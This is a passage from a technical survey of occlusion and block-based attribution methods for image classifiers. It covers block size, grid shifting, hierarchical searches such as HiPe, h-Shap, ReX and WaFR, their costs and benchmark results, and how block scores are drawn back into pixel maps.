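Large blocks can also merge separate causes. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, trained a network to recognise faults in simulated machine vibrations. They built the signals themselves, so they knew that the correct explanation for one fault was the presence of its own vibration and the absence of the other fault's. The block scores were right overall at every size, but at the largest size the two contributions merged. Blocks of that size did reduce the number of features in the frequency spectrum from 1,001 to 22. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) mentions a study of Alzheimer's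 disease whose occlusion map could not be interpreted because the window was too large.

The best size also depends on the content. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) tested how well a model finds defects in photographs of products, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For carpets, the score rose from 0.62 with the smallest window to 0.89 with a window three times as wide, then fell. For transistors, the window size made little difference. Finding defects involves the same trade-off between detail and context as attribution, although it is a different task.

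### A cue on the corner of four blocks

Suppose a cue worth 8 logits lies where four blocks meet, with a quarter of it in each. The score for removing each block depends on how the classifier uses the cue.

| How the cue works | Score of each block | Sum of the four | Score if one block holds the whole cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its parts add up | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| All its parts are needed | 8 | 32 | 8 |
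| Any part is enough | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Moving the grid so that the cue falls inside one block gives the correct effect in every row. If the cue lies on the corner where four blocks meet, the map can show four times its actual effect or no effect.

Shapley values get the total right but still dilute the cue. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single combination of blocks, the one in which all the others are visible. If we average over all combinations instead, each of the four blocks gets 2, however the cue works. A cue worth only 3 in the middle of another block would then rank higher. (Photographers tend to put their subject in the centre, so a coarse-to-fine search that first cuts the picture into quarters, as in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), can begin with exactly this problem.)

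### Moving the grid

How often does a grid split a cue? For a square cue of side c and blocks of side w, with c no larger than w, a random offset leaves the cue whole with probability

((w − c + 1) / w)².

With 32-pixel blocks, an 8-pixel cue falls within a single block 61% of the time and is split across four blocks 5% of the time. A 16-pixel cue falls within a single block only 28% of the time.

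One remedy is to repeat the probe with the grid at every possible offset and give each pixel the average score of the blocks that contained it. For the 8-pixel cue and 32-pixel blocks, this gives:

| How the cue works | Average at the cue's centre | Average 16 pixels to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Its parts add up | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| All its parts are needed | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Any part is enough | 4.9 | 1.8 |

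The cue now appears in all three cases, and the map peaks in the right place, but the map is blurred because pixels well outside the cue share its score. Averaging still misses a cue that is larger than the blocks if any part of the cue is enough for the classifier, because no offset hides all of it.

Sliding a window one pixel at a time and averaging, for each pixel, over all the windows that contain it gives the same result as averaging over every offset of the grid, except at the edges of the image. Each offset puts the pixel in a different window, and together the offsets produce every window once. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a 32-by-32-pixel window has 193 by 193 positions, which requires 37,249 passes through the classifier.

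Four grids are often enough: the original 32-pixel grid, one shifted 16 pixels sideways, one shifted 16 pixels down, and one shifted both ways. Any cue up to 17 pixels wide then lies inside a block of at least one grid, and the total is only 225 altered pictures. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses the same half-block overlap on recordings of brain activity and reports fewer abrupt jumps between neighbouring windows. Random offsets also work, and RISE uses them in its masks.

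### Two older experiments

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) varied the window size in prediction difference analysis, which replaces a window with likely content and averages the scores of overlapping windows. They were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. But with one-pixel windows, they found it hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Larger windows gave smoother maps that made this distinction readable, while very large ones gave blurred maps. They chose 10 by 10 pixels by eye.

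They also noticed that the maps for large windows were not just averages of the maps for small ones, which is what one would expect if pixels interact. An earlier version of the work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), reports that single-pixel windows traced the outlines of objects very clearly, whereas the gradient concentrated on the objects themselves. This may be partly due to the filler, since pixels on an edge are harder to predict from their neighbours than pixels in a smooth area.

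The method was slow, taking 20 minutes for one picture with AlexNet and 70 with VGG, a larger network. A 10-pixel window has 215 by 215 positions on a standard picture, so taking ten samples at each requires over 460,000 passes through the network.

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of window size on a much larger scale, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each with adversarial training. Adversarial training means training on pictures with small changes designed to cause mistakes. For each photograph, the researchers compared the map from a 29-pixel sliding square with those from squares of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. They also compared the map from a 53-pixel square with those from squares of 52 and 54 pixels. The table shows structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps.

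| Network | 29 pixels against the other sizes | 53 pixels against 52 and 54 |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The high figure for the ordinary ResNet-50 is not necessarily a good sign, because nearly blank maps also resemble one another. For the ordinary networks, even the one-pixel changes moved a picture's localisation error by about 0.1 on average (one standard deviation), against mean errors of 0.35 and 0.46. Averages over the whole dataset hide these changes because improvements on some pictures offset losses on others.

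Adversarial training had a striking effect on the gradients. They became smooth enough to show the outline of a goblet, and they stayed far more similar when Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the picture. By rank correlation, the similarity was about 36 times as high as for the ordinary networks. But the sliding-square maps did not become consistently steadier across large changes in size. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because the training protects against changes to individual pixels, not to whole patches. A smooth gradient is therefore no sign that block scores will be stable. (The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate, at 51% and 56% on ImageNet compared with 69% and 76%.)

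### Transformers have blocks of their own

These experiments used convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Missing blocks affect vision transformers much less. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random 16 by 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. With half of the patches gone, ResNet50 classified 0.1% of the pictures correctly, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. This suggests that hiding one small block will often change a transformer's output very little, so a block size that works for a ResNet may produce a nearly blank map.

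A transformer divides the image into patches, one per token, so dropping tokens removes a block exactly only if the block's borders line up with patch borders. When they do not, Jain and colleagues drop every token that the block touches, which they say removes slightly more area. For a single block, the excess can be large. In a grid of 28-pixel blocks, the second block along the diagonal runs from pixel 28 to 56 in both directions and touches three 16-pixel patches each way. Dropping their tokens removes 48 by 48 pixels, nearly three times the area of the block. Blocks of 32 pixels with shifts of 16 avoid this because all their borders line up with patch borders.

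Aligning the masks with the network's patch grid can matter even when one blacks out pixels and keeps all the tokens. When Naseer and colleagues moved their masks off the grid, the overall trend was similar, but the accuracy of ViT-L, a large transformer, fell.

The network's patches show up in pixel-level maps as well. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a visible patchwork of 16-pixel squares in gradient-based maps of a transformer, but not of two ResNets. The first layer explains it. It turns the pixels of each patch into a token by multiplying them by a fixed matrix E, so the slopes of those pixels are

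slopes in the patch = Eᵀ × (gradient at the patch's token).

Adjacent pixels on either side of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens, so the saliency map can change abruptly there. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a similar texture in gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows, but bases this only on looking at the maps.

Two studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, suggest that the patch grid also affects what a network can detect. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well the colours of a chequered grid could be recovered from a model's vision encoder. Cells that lay mostly inside one patch were easier to recover than cells that crossed patch borders. In *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), models had to count the cells of such a grid, and their accuracy collapsed when the cell edges lined up with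 the patch borders. The researchers had chosen the number of colours to make this collapse visible. The findings are compatible because a patch that contains one colour is easy to read, but an edge that falls exactly between two patches does not appear inside either.

For a transformer, shifting the blocks changes only which parts of the picture are perturbed. Shifting the picture instead also changes how the evidence is divided among the network's patches, which may change the target score.

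### Grids, superpixels and atlases

In medical imaging, the named regions of an anatomical atlas are an alternative to grids and superpixels.

| Partition | Reproducible? | Comparable across pictures? | What the scores depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Yes, from its size and offset | If the pictures are aligned | Where the borders happen to fall |
| Superpixels | Only with the same algorithm and settings | Hardly, as each picture has its own blocks | Colours, edges and the number of blocks |
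| Atlas | Yes, with the same atlas and alignment procedure | Yes, region by region | How the atlas draws its borders, and the sizes of its regions |

Superpixels are less likely than squares to cut through an object with a clear outline, which reduces the corner problem. But they can still split a cue without such an outline, such as a texture that runs across several colours. The same method can also use different blocks. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes LIME with quick shift, an algorithm that clusters pixels by position and colour, whereas Bansal and colleagues ran LIME with another algorithm, SLIC. *LIMEcraft* also lets users choose superpixels by hand. These can match meaningful parts, but then the map can only show the importance of regions that the user thought to select.

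In Bansal and colleagues' tests, changing the number of superpixels made LIME's average insertion score vary 130 times as much as changing the random seed did. Maps that share superpixel borders can also look similar even if they rank the regions differently. When Bansal and colleagues changed only the seed, the maps differed considerably by structural similarity but looked alike on a measure that compares the directions of edges. They suspect that the shared borders caused this likeness.

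Atlases suit brain scans because software can warp every scan to a common template. *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Rieke, Eitel and colleagues, 2018) compares four maps for a network that separated patients from healthy people with 77% accuracy. Two of the maps used gradients, one the plain gradient and the other guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass. The other two were made by hiding part of the scan, either with a 40 × 40 × 40 mm cube that slid through it or one atlas region at a time.

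All four maps highlighted the temporal lobe, but to very different degrees. Averaged over the patients, the middle temporal region's share of the total score was 6.1% with the plain gradient, 7.0% with guided backpropagation, 12.1% with the cube and 29.7% with the atlas. Rieke and colleagues argue that neither the cube nor a single region can cover evidence spread over the whole cortex, so they recommend gradient methods where such evidence is likely. *Understanding 3D CNN Behavior for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis from Brain PET Scan* (2019) reports the same weakness of occlusion on another type of scan.

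The recommendation is sensible, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. Hiding a larger region removes more tissue, which tends to raise the region's score. If every point in the region then receives that score, adding up the points counts the region's size twice. A widely spread gradient map may reflect either spread-out evidence or noise.

Atlas regions and aligned grids, unlike superpixels, allow a summary over many people. OSCAR depends on this when it ranks the same block across a whole dataset.

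### Averaging over several sizes

Instead of choosing one size, one can average over several. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, did this for networks that predict how authentic people find a picture. They centred square masks of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel in turn, replaced the contents with zeros, and recorded the fall in the predicted rating. A pixel's score is the plain average:

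score = (Δ₃ + Δ₁₇ + Δ₆₅) / 3.

The full set contains 150,528 altered pictures for each image and network. Processing one image for all 60 trained networks took about two hours, so the full set was used on only a small sample.

Averaging the maps from different block sizes can show small details and large objects in one map, but it hides which block size produced each effect. The scores below are invented.

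| Pixel | 3 pixels | 17 pixels | 65 pixels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a small, essential mark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the middle of a large object | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Between evidence for and against | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| On an empty wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the maps gives the small mark and the large object the same score, although only the mark matters at every size. The pixel between opposing pieces of evidence looks as irrelevant as the wall because their effects cancel. Even with equal weights, the effects and artefacts of the largest mask will usually dominate the average, because it covers 469 times the area of the smallest. Rescaling each map before averaging would fix this imbalance but not the cancellation.

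Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. As Bansal and colleagues averaged SmoothGrad over more noisy copies, the similarity between the ordinary ResNet-50's maps and the plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained one rose to as much as 1.4 times its original value. A reader could easily conclude that the two networks work the same way.

### Choosing a size

It is better to choose several block sizes and offsets before looking at any map, because afterwards it is tempting to keep the size that highlights the expected object. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, suppose the blocks are 16, 32 and 56 pixels wide, and each grid is used unshifted and shifted by half a block horizontally, vertically and both ways. This takes 1,148 forward passes, including one for the unchanged image, which is about as many as LIME uses by default. For a transformer with 16-pixel patches, blocks of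 32 and 64 pixels with shifts of 16 and 32 pixels line up with the patch borders, although the 64-pixel grid leaves narrower blocks at the edge of the image.

The separate maps are more informative than their average:

- A place that scores highly at every size and offset probably contains a small cue that the classifier needs.
- One that appears only with large blocks may contain redundant evidence, such as the fence, or several cues that the block has merged.
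- If a high score disappears when the grid moves by half a block, the border or the filler may have caused it.

An artefact of the baseline used to fill the blocks can persist when block size and offset change, so at least one run should use a different baseline. Researchers can then report which regions ranked near the top in every run, and the sizes, offsets and baselines at which the others dropped out.

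## Searching from coarse blocks to fine ones

Testing every block in a grid, at several block sizes, is practical for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. An image of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels contains 262,144 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and nearly all of them may have no effect on the classifier's output. Hierarchical methods therefore test a few large blocks, split only those that affect the output, test the pieces, and repeat until the blocks are small enough.

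The saving depends on the assumption, which *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* states explicitly, that if an area doesn't contain what the classifier looks for, no part of it does either. This is true of what the image contains, but the search relies on scores, and a large block can score zero because its evidence cancels out or another block duplicates it. The results therefore depend heavily on how a method tests a block before deciding whether to split it.

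### Three ways to test a block

The simplest test removes one block at a time. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) builds on this test with a method called Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe. For a standard picture, HiPe starts with 49 squares, each 56 pixels wide and overlapping its neighbours by half, and fills each in turn with its own mean colour. If the target score falls, HiPe adds the decrease to a saliency map at every pixel in the square. It then halves the width of the squares and tests only the places where the map has reached the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. One very strong region raises this midpoint, so the search soon drops everything else.

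On a ResNet50, HiPe took just under a second per picture, against about 24 seconds for RISE, and produced maps of similar quality. On the VOC07 photographs, the highest point of the map fell on the right object 85.6% of the time for HiPe and 88.9% for RISE. HiPe did better on insertion (0.67 against 0.65) and worse on deletion (0.42 against 0.39). Cooper and colleagues concede that HiPe misses cases in which two distant objects, such as a microwave and an oven, matter more together than their separate effects suggest.

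h-Shap, the method of *Fast Hierarchical Games*, tests blocks in combination. It cuts the picture into quadrants, runs the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants, and computes their exact Shapley values. It then does the same inside every quadrant whose value exceeds a threshold, with the rest of the picture hidden. If the picture has n blocks of the smallest size and k of them are relevant, this takes at most

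16 × k × log₄(n)

forward passes. For one relevant block among 262,144, that is 16 × 9 = 144.

h-Shap suits tasks in which one instance anywhere is enough, such as finding an infected cell in a blood smear. Every copy then gets a positive value, however many there are. In a test with coloured shapes, where the network had to say whether a picture contained a cross, h-Shap was as accurate with six crosses as with one. But if a quadrant border cuts the only cross in half, neither half is enough once the rest is hidden, and the search has nothing to follow. Danese and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, here the probability that a random pixel of the target outranks a random pixel from its surroundings. It fell from 0.885 for a target that lined up with the blocks to 0.522, about chance, for a target centred where four blocks meet. Averaging over shifted partitions would help. Blocks that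 are too small cause a similar failure: a piece of a malaria cell 5 pixels wide was not enough for the network to recognise the cell.

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, look at whether the classifier's answer changes, not at how far its score falls. Their tool, ReX, cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and tests all the combinations. A block's responsibility is

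1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other blocks one must hide before hiding this block changes the answer. Take the picture with two goldfish, and suppose that the classifier answers "goldfish" whenever it can see a fish. Hiding one fish changes nothing, but it does change the answer once the other fish is hidden, so k is 1 and each fish has a responsibility of ½. The weed and the water have none.

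ReX splits the responsible blocks again. If two blocks work only as a pair, it keeps one intact while splitting the other, which avoids h-Shap's problem with borders. If all four blocks are equally responsible, as they are when the cue is in the middle, it starts again with a different partition. It averages the results over random partitions, for instance 20 of them, and then restores pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives its original answer again. The restored pixels cover 3–5% of the picture on average. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) describes an earlier version designed for partly hidden objects, whose visible parts can be far apart. ReX needs only the classifier's top answer, not its scores, but in the worst case the number of forward passes is proportional to the number of pixels.

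### WaFR, step by step

Danese and colleagues' method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR, November 2026), goes back to removing one block at a time and adds a second probe for the areas the search leaves unsplit. For an image larger than the network's usual input, the method works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the intact image. Divide the image into a 4 by 4 grid and compute the removal score of each of the 16 blocks, using a coarse mean-colour copy of the image as the baseline.
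2. Find the largest removal score at this depth, ignoring signs. Select every block whose own score, also without its sign, is more than a quarter of it.
3. Split each selected block into four quadrants and compute their removal scores. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a new maximum at each depth, until the blocks are at most 8 pixels wide or the budget of 2,048 passes runs out. If the budget is short, the blocks with the largest scores go first.
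4. Divide the whole image into a 16 by 16 grid and run the classifier on 127 random masks, each of which hides about half of the image. Fit a linear model that gives each of the 256 patches an effect.
5. Combine the two results. Pixels in small blocks with a positive search score come first, and all other pixels follow in the order that the linear model gives them.

If the largest scores in step 2 are 6, −3, 2 and 1, the cut-off is 1.5 and the search splits the first three blocks, including the −3 block, which was lowering the target score. Because the cut-off is relative, the block with the largest score always meets it unless every score is zero. The search will therefore end in some small block even if no block had much effect, so a sharp peak in the map does not prove that there is a strong cue there.

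The fit in step 4 has more unknown effects than outputs, so an ordinary linear fit would have no unique solution. WaFR adds a penalty that pushes most effects to zero and uses Haar wavelets to describe groups of neighbouring patches together. Many patches end up tied at zero, so WaFR separates them by adding a small term for the difference between the average output with a patch visible and with it hidden.

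The search score in step 5 strongly favours small blocks. For a pixel p, it is

Σ 2^(−(depth of p − depth of Q)) × max(Δ(Q), 0) / (area of Q)²,

summed over all the tested blocks Q that contain p, where the depth of p is that of the smallest of these blocks. If a quadrant has the same removal score as the block it came from, it has a quarter of the area and so contributes 16 times as much. The formula also halves the larger block's share, which makes the ratio 32 to 1.

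### What the search costs

The first two steps take 17 passes, and each split takes four more. If the search splits at most k blocks at each depth, the number of passes is at most

17 + 4 × k × depth,

where the depth is the number of times a starting block must be halved to reach the final size. An image of 8,192 pixels a side has starting blocks of 2,048 pixels, and seven halvings bring them down to 16. With k = 4, the bound is 17 + 4 × 4 × 7 = 129 passes, or 256 with the regression. Removing every 16-pixel block in turn takes 262,145, over a thousand times as many.

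| Side of the image | Depth | Search, k = 4 | Search and regression | Every 16-pixel block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pixels | 4 | 81 | 208 | 4,097 |
| 2,048 pixels | 5 | 97 | 224 | 16,385 |
| 4,096 pixels | 6 | 113 | 240 | 65,537 |
| 8,192 pixels | 7 | 129 | 256 | 262,145 |

Doubling the side of the image adds only 16 passes to the search. (With Danese and colleagues' own final size of 8 pixels, the largest image has a depth of 8 and the search bound is 145.)

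The bound is useful only if k stays small, and nobody knows k in advance. Suppose the evidence fills one starting block evenly, so that every piece passes the cut-off. The search must then split 1 block, then 4, 16, 64 and 256. This leaves 1,024 blocks of 64 pixels, and the budget allows it to split only 135 of them. Without a budget, a search that split every block would need 349,521 passes to reach blocks of 16 pixels, a third more than the exhaustive method, because it would also test all the larger blocks.

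Real images fall between these extremes. In tissue images 8,192 pixels on a side, the search split an average of 3.3 blocks per depth at the start and 27.4 further down. None of the searches on tissue images or product photographs ran out of passes, although one used 1,857 of its 1,921.

### Small targets in large images

Danese and colleagues first tested WaFR on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained small networks to detect a chequered square, 16 to 256 pixels wide, among squares with other patterns on a textured background. In images from 256 to 8,192 pixels a side, WaFR's highest-ranked pixel lay on the chequered square at least 99.5% of the time. Each doubling of the image's side length added 4.7 passes on average.

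Danese and colleagues then gave other methods about the same number of passes. At 512 pixels, HiPe found the target in 99.9% of cases and WaFR in 99.6%. At 8,192 pixels, HiPe found it in 3.6% and RISE in 25%. At that size, about 200 passes let Occlusion test a grid of only 14 by 14 blocks, each about 585 pixels wide. By Cooper and colleagues' formula, HiPe needs 144 passes for its first layer alone, which leaves few for refinement. The result is strong evidence for searching when passes are scarce, but the scenes also suit WaFR very well, because each has one compact target and Danese and colleagues kept only scenes in which removing it changed the network's answer.

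The other tests used real images. VisA and Real-IAD contain photographs of manufactured products with marked defects, up to 2,992 pixels a side. CAMELYON16 contains microscope slides of lymph nodes with marked tumours. Danese and colleagues used crops of these slides, up to 8,192 pixels a side, and complete slides, up to 110,848 pixels a side. In the table, "share" is the fraction of a map's positive score that lies inside the box around the defect or tumour. PartitionSHAP, which estimates Owen values over a tree of nested blocks, did not run on the largest crops and photographs.

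| Method | VisA, AUROC | VisA, share | Real-IAD, AUROC | Real-IAD, share | Tumour crops, AUROC | Tumour crops, share | Whole slides, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.648 | 0.957 | 0.895 | 0.684 | 0.220 | 0.949 |
| Occlusion | 0.769 | 0.237 | 0.823 | 0.298 | 0.568 | 0.120 | 0.625 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.959 | 0.031 | 0.620 | 0.049 | 0.608 |
| Sobol indices | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.917 | 0.376 | 0.752 | 0.157 | – |
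| PartitionSHAP | 0.825 | 0.377 | 0.874 | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.244 | 0.736 |
| h-Shap | 0.652 | 0.429 | 0.664 | 0.357 | 0.560 | 0.185 | 0.922 |
| HiPe, no limit on passes | 0.904 | 0.212 | 0.953 | 0.273 | 0.688 | 0.129 | – |

On the product photographs, WaFR has by far the largest share inside the box, but on AUROC it only ties with RISE. RISE's share is low largely because its scores are positive everywhere, so most of the total lies outside any small box. WaFR gives everything outside its fine blocks a negative score, and negative scores don't count toward the share. When Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of pixels in each VisA map, RISE's share rose to 0.585, much closer to WaFR's 0.658.

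On the tumour crops, Sobol indices had a clearly higher AUROC, and PartitionSHAP's share was slightly but not significantly larger. HiPe matched WaFR's AUROC on all three sets of images, but its share was much smaller and it needed roughly three to five times as many passes.

Removing each stage of WaFR in turn shows that the search finds the most important pixel and the regression ranks the rest of the image. Without the search, the highest-ranked pixel hit the synthetic target in 66.5% of cases, down from 99.7%. Without the regression, the hit rate stayed at 99.7%, but the AUROC on VisA fell by 0.120. WaFR normally skips the search at 224 by 224 pixels and uses 1,023 masks for the regression. Adding the search at that size made deletion and insertion results worse.

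### Whole slides, and a win for gradients

The slide classifier cuts each slide into patches of 224 pixels, scores them and combines the scores. WaFR's smallest block on a slide is one such patch. When WaFR hides a patch, the nearly uniform filler usually fails the classifier's check for tissue, so the classifier leaves the patch out. This is similar to dropping tokens from a transformer, and avoids much of the problem of unnatural images.

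WaFR needed a median of 176 passes per slide and reached a patch-level AUROC of 0.949, against 0.625 for Occlusion. However, Occlusion used only a 7 by 7 grid, whose blocks can be more than 15,000 pixels wide on the largest slides. h-Shap reached 0.922 on the 31 of 45 slides that it finished within 40,000 passes, where its difference from WaFR was not significant. On one slide that Danese and colleagues timed, h-Shap took 27,968 passes and WaFR took 458. HiPe needed a median of 88,997 passes, and its AUROC on ten tumour slides was 0.870, against 0.947 for WaFR.

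Several gradient-based methods did even better. The plain gradient scored 0.994 and Grad-CAM 0.993, each with a single forward and backward pass. SmoothGrad scored 0.943, about the same as WaFR, and Integrated Gradients only 0.392, on ten slides. The test compares whole patches, so speckle inside a patch has little effect on the score. These results give anyone with access to this classifier's internals no reason to run a block search.

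The order was different on composite images made of four photographs of different classes. The measure was the share of a map's positive score that fell in the quarter showing the class under study, so an uninformative map would get 0.25.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 0.915 | 0.896 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.548 | 0.417 |
| Plain gradient | 0.451 | 0.434 |
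| Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.395 |

Scattered noise lowers this score because positive speckle in the other three quarters counts against the map. Danese and colleagues explained an object detector on aerial photographs. Integrated Gradients put its highest point on an object of the right class in 80% of images, compared with 72% for WaFR, but the difference is not significant with 20 images. WaFR's AUROC was 0.975, while that of Integrated Gradients was 0.494. The detector's output was the highest score in any part of the image, so the gradient was zero everywhere else and the Integrated Gradients map missed the other objects of that class.

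### Two copies of the same evidence

Any method that removes one block at a time misses redundant evidence, and a search makes this worse because it never tests the parts of a block it has passed over. Suppose an image has two identical marks in opposite corners. Either mark alone adds 8 points to the target score, and both together also add 8. A faint stain in a third block adds 1 point.

| Starting block | Removal score | Above the cut-off of 0.25? |
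|---|---|---|
| First mark | 0 | No |
| Second mark | 0 | No |
| Stain | 1 | Yes |
| Each of the other 13 | 0 | No |

The search splits only the block with the stain, and keeps splitting until it reaches the smallest block size. The random masks do better because they sometimes hide both marks. With enough masks, each mark would get an effect of about 4 and the stain 1. But the final ranking puts the fine blocks from the search first, so the stain still ranks highest. In an image of 8,192 pixels a side, the marks appear below it, and only as patches 512 pixels wide.

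Danese and colleagues show the failure with an artificial classifier that needed only one copy of the target. WaFR found only one copy whether the image contained two or four. With trained networks and two or four copies, WaFR, h-Shap, Occlusion and RISE each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. In theory h-Shap should find them all. It may have missed some because its threshold kept only the highest-scoring blocks at each depth.

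WaFR finds evidence much more easily when it works only in combination, because removing any part lowers the score. In a test with 16 targets and an artificial classifier that output the lowest of the targets' scores, WaFR found 98.8% of the targets in 591 passes.

Copies that lie close together also cause less trouble, since removing a large block removes them all at once. This probably explains why, with a second slide classifier, WaFR reached an AUROC of 0.939 with 200 passes, while removing each patch on its own took a median of 18,299 passes and reached only 0.561. A tumour usually covers many patches, and the classifier can do without any one of them. Separate tumours on the same slide remain a problem. On slides with several tumours, the top 5% of patches in WaFR's ranking touched only 51.7% of the tumours on average, though this was more than with any other perturbation method in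 the comparison.

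## Turning block scores back into an image

A method ends with one score per block, whether it tests every block of a grid or searches from coarse blocks to fine ones. The word "reconstruction" can mean two different operations. Mapping back draws the finished scores as a full-size attribution map, which affects only how they look and takes no further forward passes. Rebuilding the input reduces the image to a few numbers per block, changes one of them, makes a full-size image from the result and runs the classifier on it, so it affects what the scores measure.

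### Copying, dividing and averaging

Suppose a square cue, 16 pixels wide, adds 8 logits to the target score, and nothing around it affects the classifier. Removing a block that contains the whole cue lowers the score by 8, whether the block is 16 or 128 pixels wide. The simplest way to draw a block's score is to copy it to every pixel in the block. Another is to divide it equally among those pixels.

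| | 16-pixel block | 128-pixel block |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the block | 256 | 16,384 |
| Value per pixel, copied | 8 | 8 |
| Value per pixel, divided by area | 0.03125 | 0.00049 |
| Total over the block, copied | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Total over the block, divided by area | 8 | 8 |

Copying a block's score to each of its pixels lets the reader see directly the effect of removing that block. But the larger block fills 64 times as much of the map with the same colour, so any measure that adds up the map counts its score 64 times as heavily. Dividing the score by the block's area keeps the total right but makes the cue almost invisible in the larger block. The colour is faint there because the block is large, and shouldn't be taken as a sign that the classifier relies little on the cue.

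Copying a block's score to each of its pixels and dividing the score equally among them give the same map, apart from its scale, when the blocks are equal squares. Superpixels vary in size, so the two rules can rank them differently. If a superpixel of 100 pixels scores 2 and one of 1,000 pixels scores 5, copying ranks the larger one first. Dividing gives 0.02 and 0.005 per pixel, which ranks the smaller one first. A deletion test that removes a fixed number of pixels at each step will tend to favour the divided map, because that map ranks blocks by damage per pixel.

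Overlapping blocks call for the same averaging as sliding windows and shifted grids. In *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024) average the scores of all the windows that cover a pixel. They trained a small classifier to predict an attribute, such as hair colour, from one patch of a face, and used its confidence as the patch's score instead of a removal score. The averaging works the same way for any score.

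Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, scored each pixel by the average drop in class probability across the windows that covered it. They moved a 5-pixel window one pixel at a time across images 32 pixels wide. A pixel in the middle lies in 25 windows and a corner pixel in only one, so values near the edges are noisier. Averaging also blurs the map. If only one pixel matters, it appears as a bump nine pixels wide, and the pixel beside it shares 20 of its 25 windows and so gets 80% of its score.

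### Smooth maps

Interpolation removes the visible squares by blending neighbouring scores. In bilinear interpolation, the usual method, each pixel's value is a weighted average of the scores at the four nearest block centres, with more weight on nearer centres. If two neighbouring blocks have scores of 8 and 0, the map falls steadily between their centres, reaching 6 a quarter of the way along and 4 halfway.

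The values between block centres are interpolated, not measured. A 7 by 7 grid on a standard image gives 49 scores, which interpolation spreads over 50,176 pixels. The map's highest point is always at the centre of a block, wherever the cue is. If an 8-pixel cue sits in the corner of a 32-pixel block, the peak is about 17 pixels from the cue's centre. Copying each score across its whole block makes a cruder-looking map, but the visible squares show the method's resolution.

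Overlapping windows can produce a map that is as smooth as one made from 49 separate blocks but contains more information. If the cue moves a few pixels, different windows cover it and the peak moves too, whereas moving the cue within one of the 49 blocks doesn't change the map. Readers cannot tell the two kinds of map apart by eye, so a smooth map needs a note on how many blocks the method tested and where they were.

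Grad-CAM and related methods have the same problem because they enlarge small maps from inside the network. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) replaces bilinear interpolation with a Gaussian blend of the whole grid, to reflect how many pixels each grid cell covers. The paper says the change is not meant to increase resolution. *CAMERAS* (2021) identifies interpolation as the only possible outside influence on its maps, and argues that bilinear interpolation is more accurate when the small map is closer in size to the image.

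*FeatUp* (2024) notes that class activation maps cannot resolve small objects because they are built from coarse features. It uses a trained upsampler to enlarge a 14 by 14 grid of features to 224 by 224 before computing the map. These maps did better in tests that hide the most salient region. The extra sharpness comes partly from what the upsampler learned in training, so it is a prediction of where the finer features lie.

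RISE avoids interpolating after the fact by making the alteration itself smooth. Each block fades towards the baseline most strongly at its centre and only a little at its border. Pihlgren and Främling extended this idea to other scoring rules. If w_s is the score of block s, and M_s(p) is how strongly altering that block changes pixel p, from 0 to 1, the pixel's value is

w(p) = Σ_s w_s × M_s(p) / Σ_s M_s(p).

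Suppose again that two neighbouring blocks score 8 and 0. A pixel on their border, which both masks alter by 0.5, gets 4. A pixel nearer the first centre, with mask values of 0.9 and 0.1, gets 7.2. An advantage over plain interpolation is that these weights are the amounts by which the method altered each pixel. But each block still has only one score, so differences between pixels inside a block come from the shape of the masks and the scores of the neighbours.

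### More than 300 pipelines

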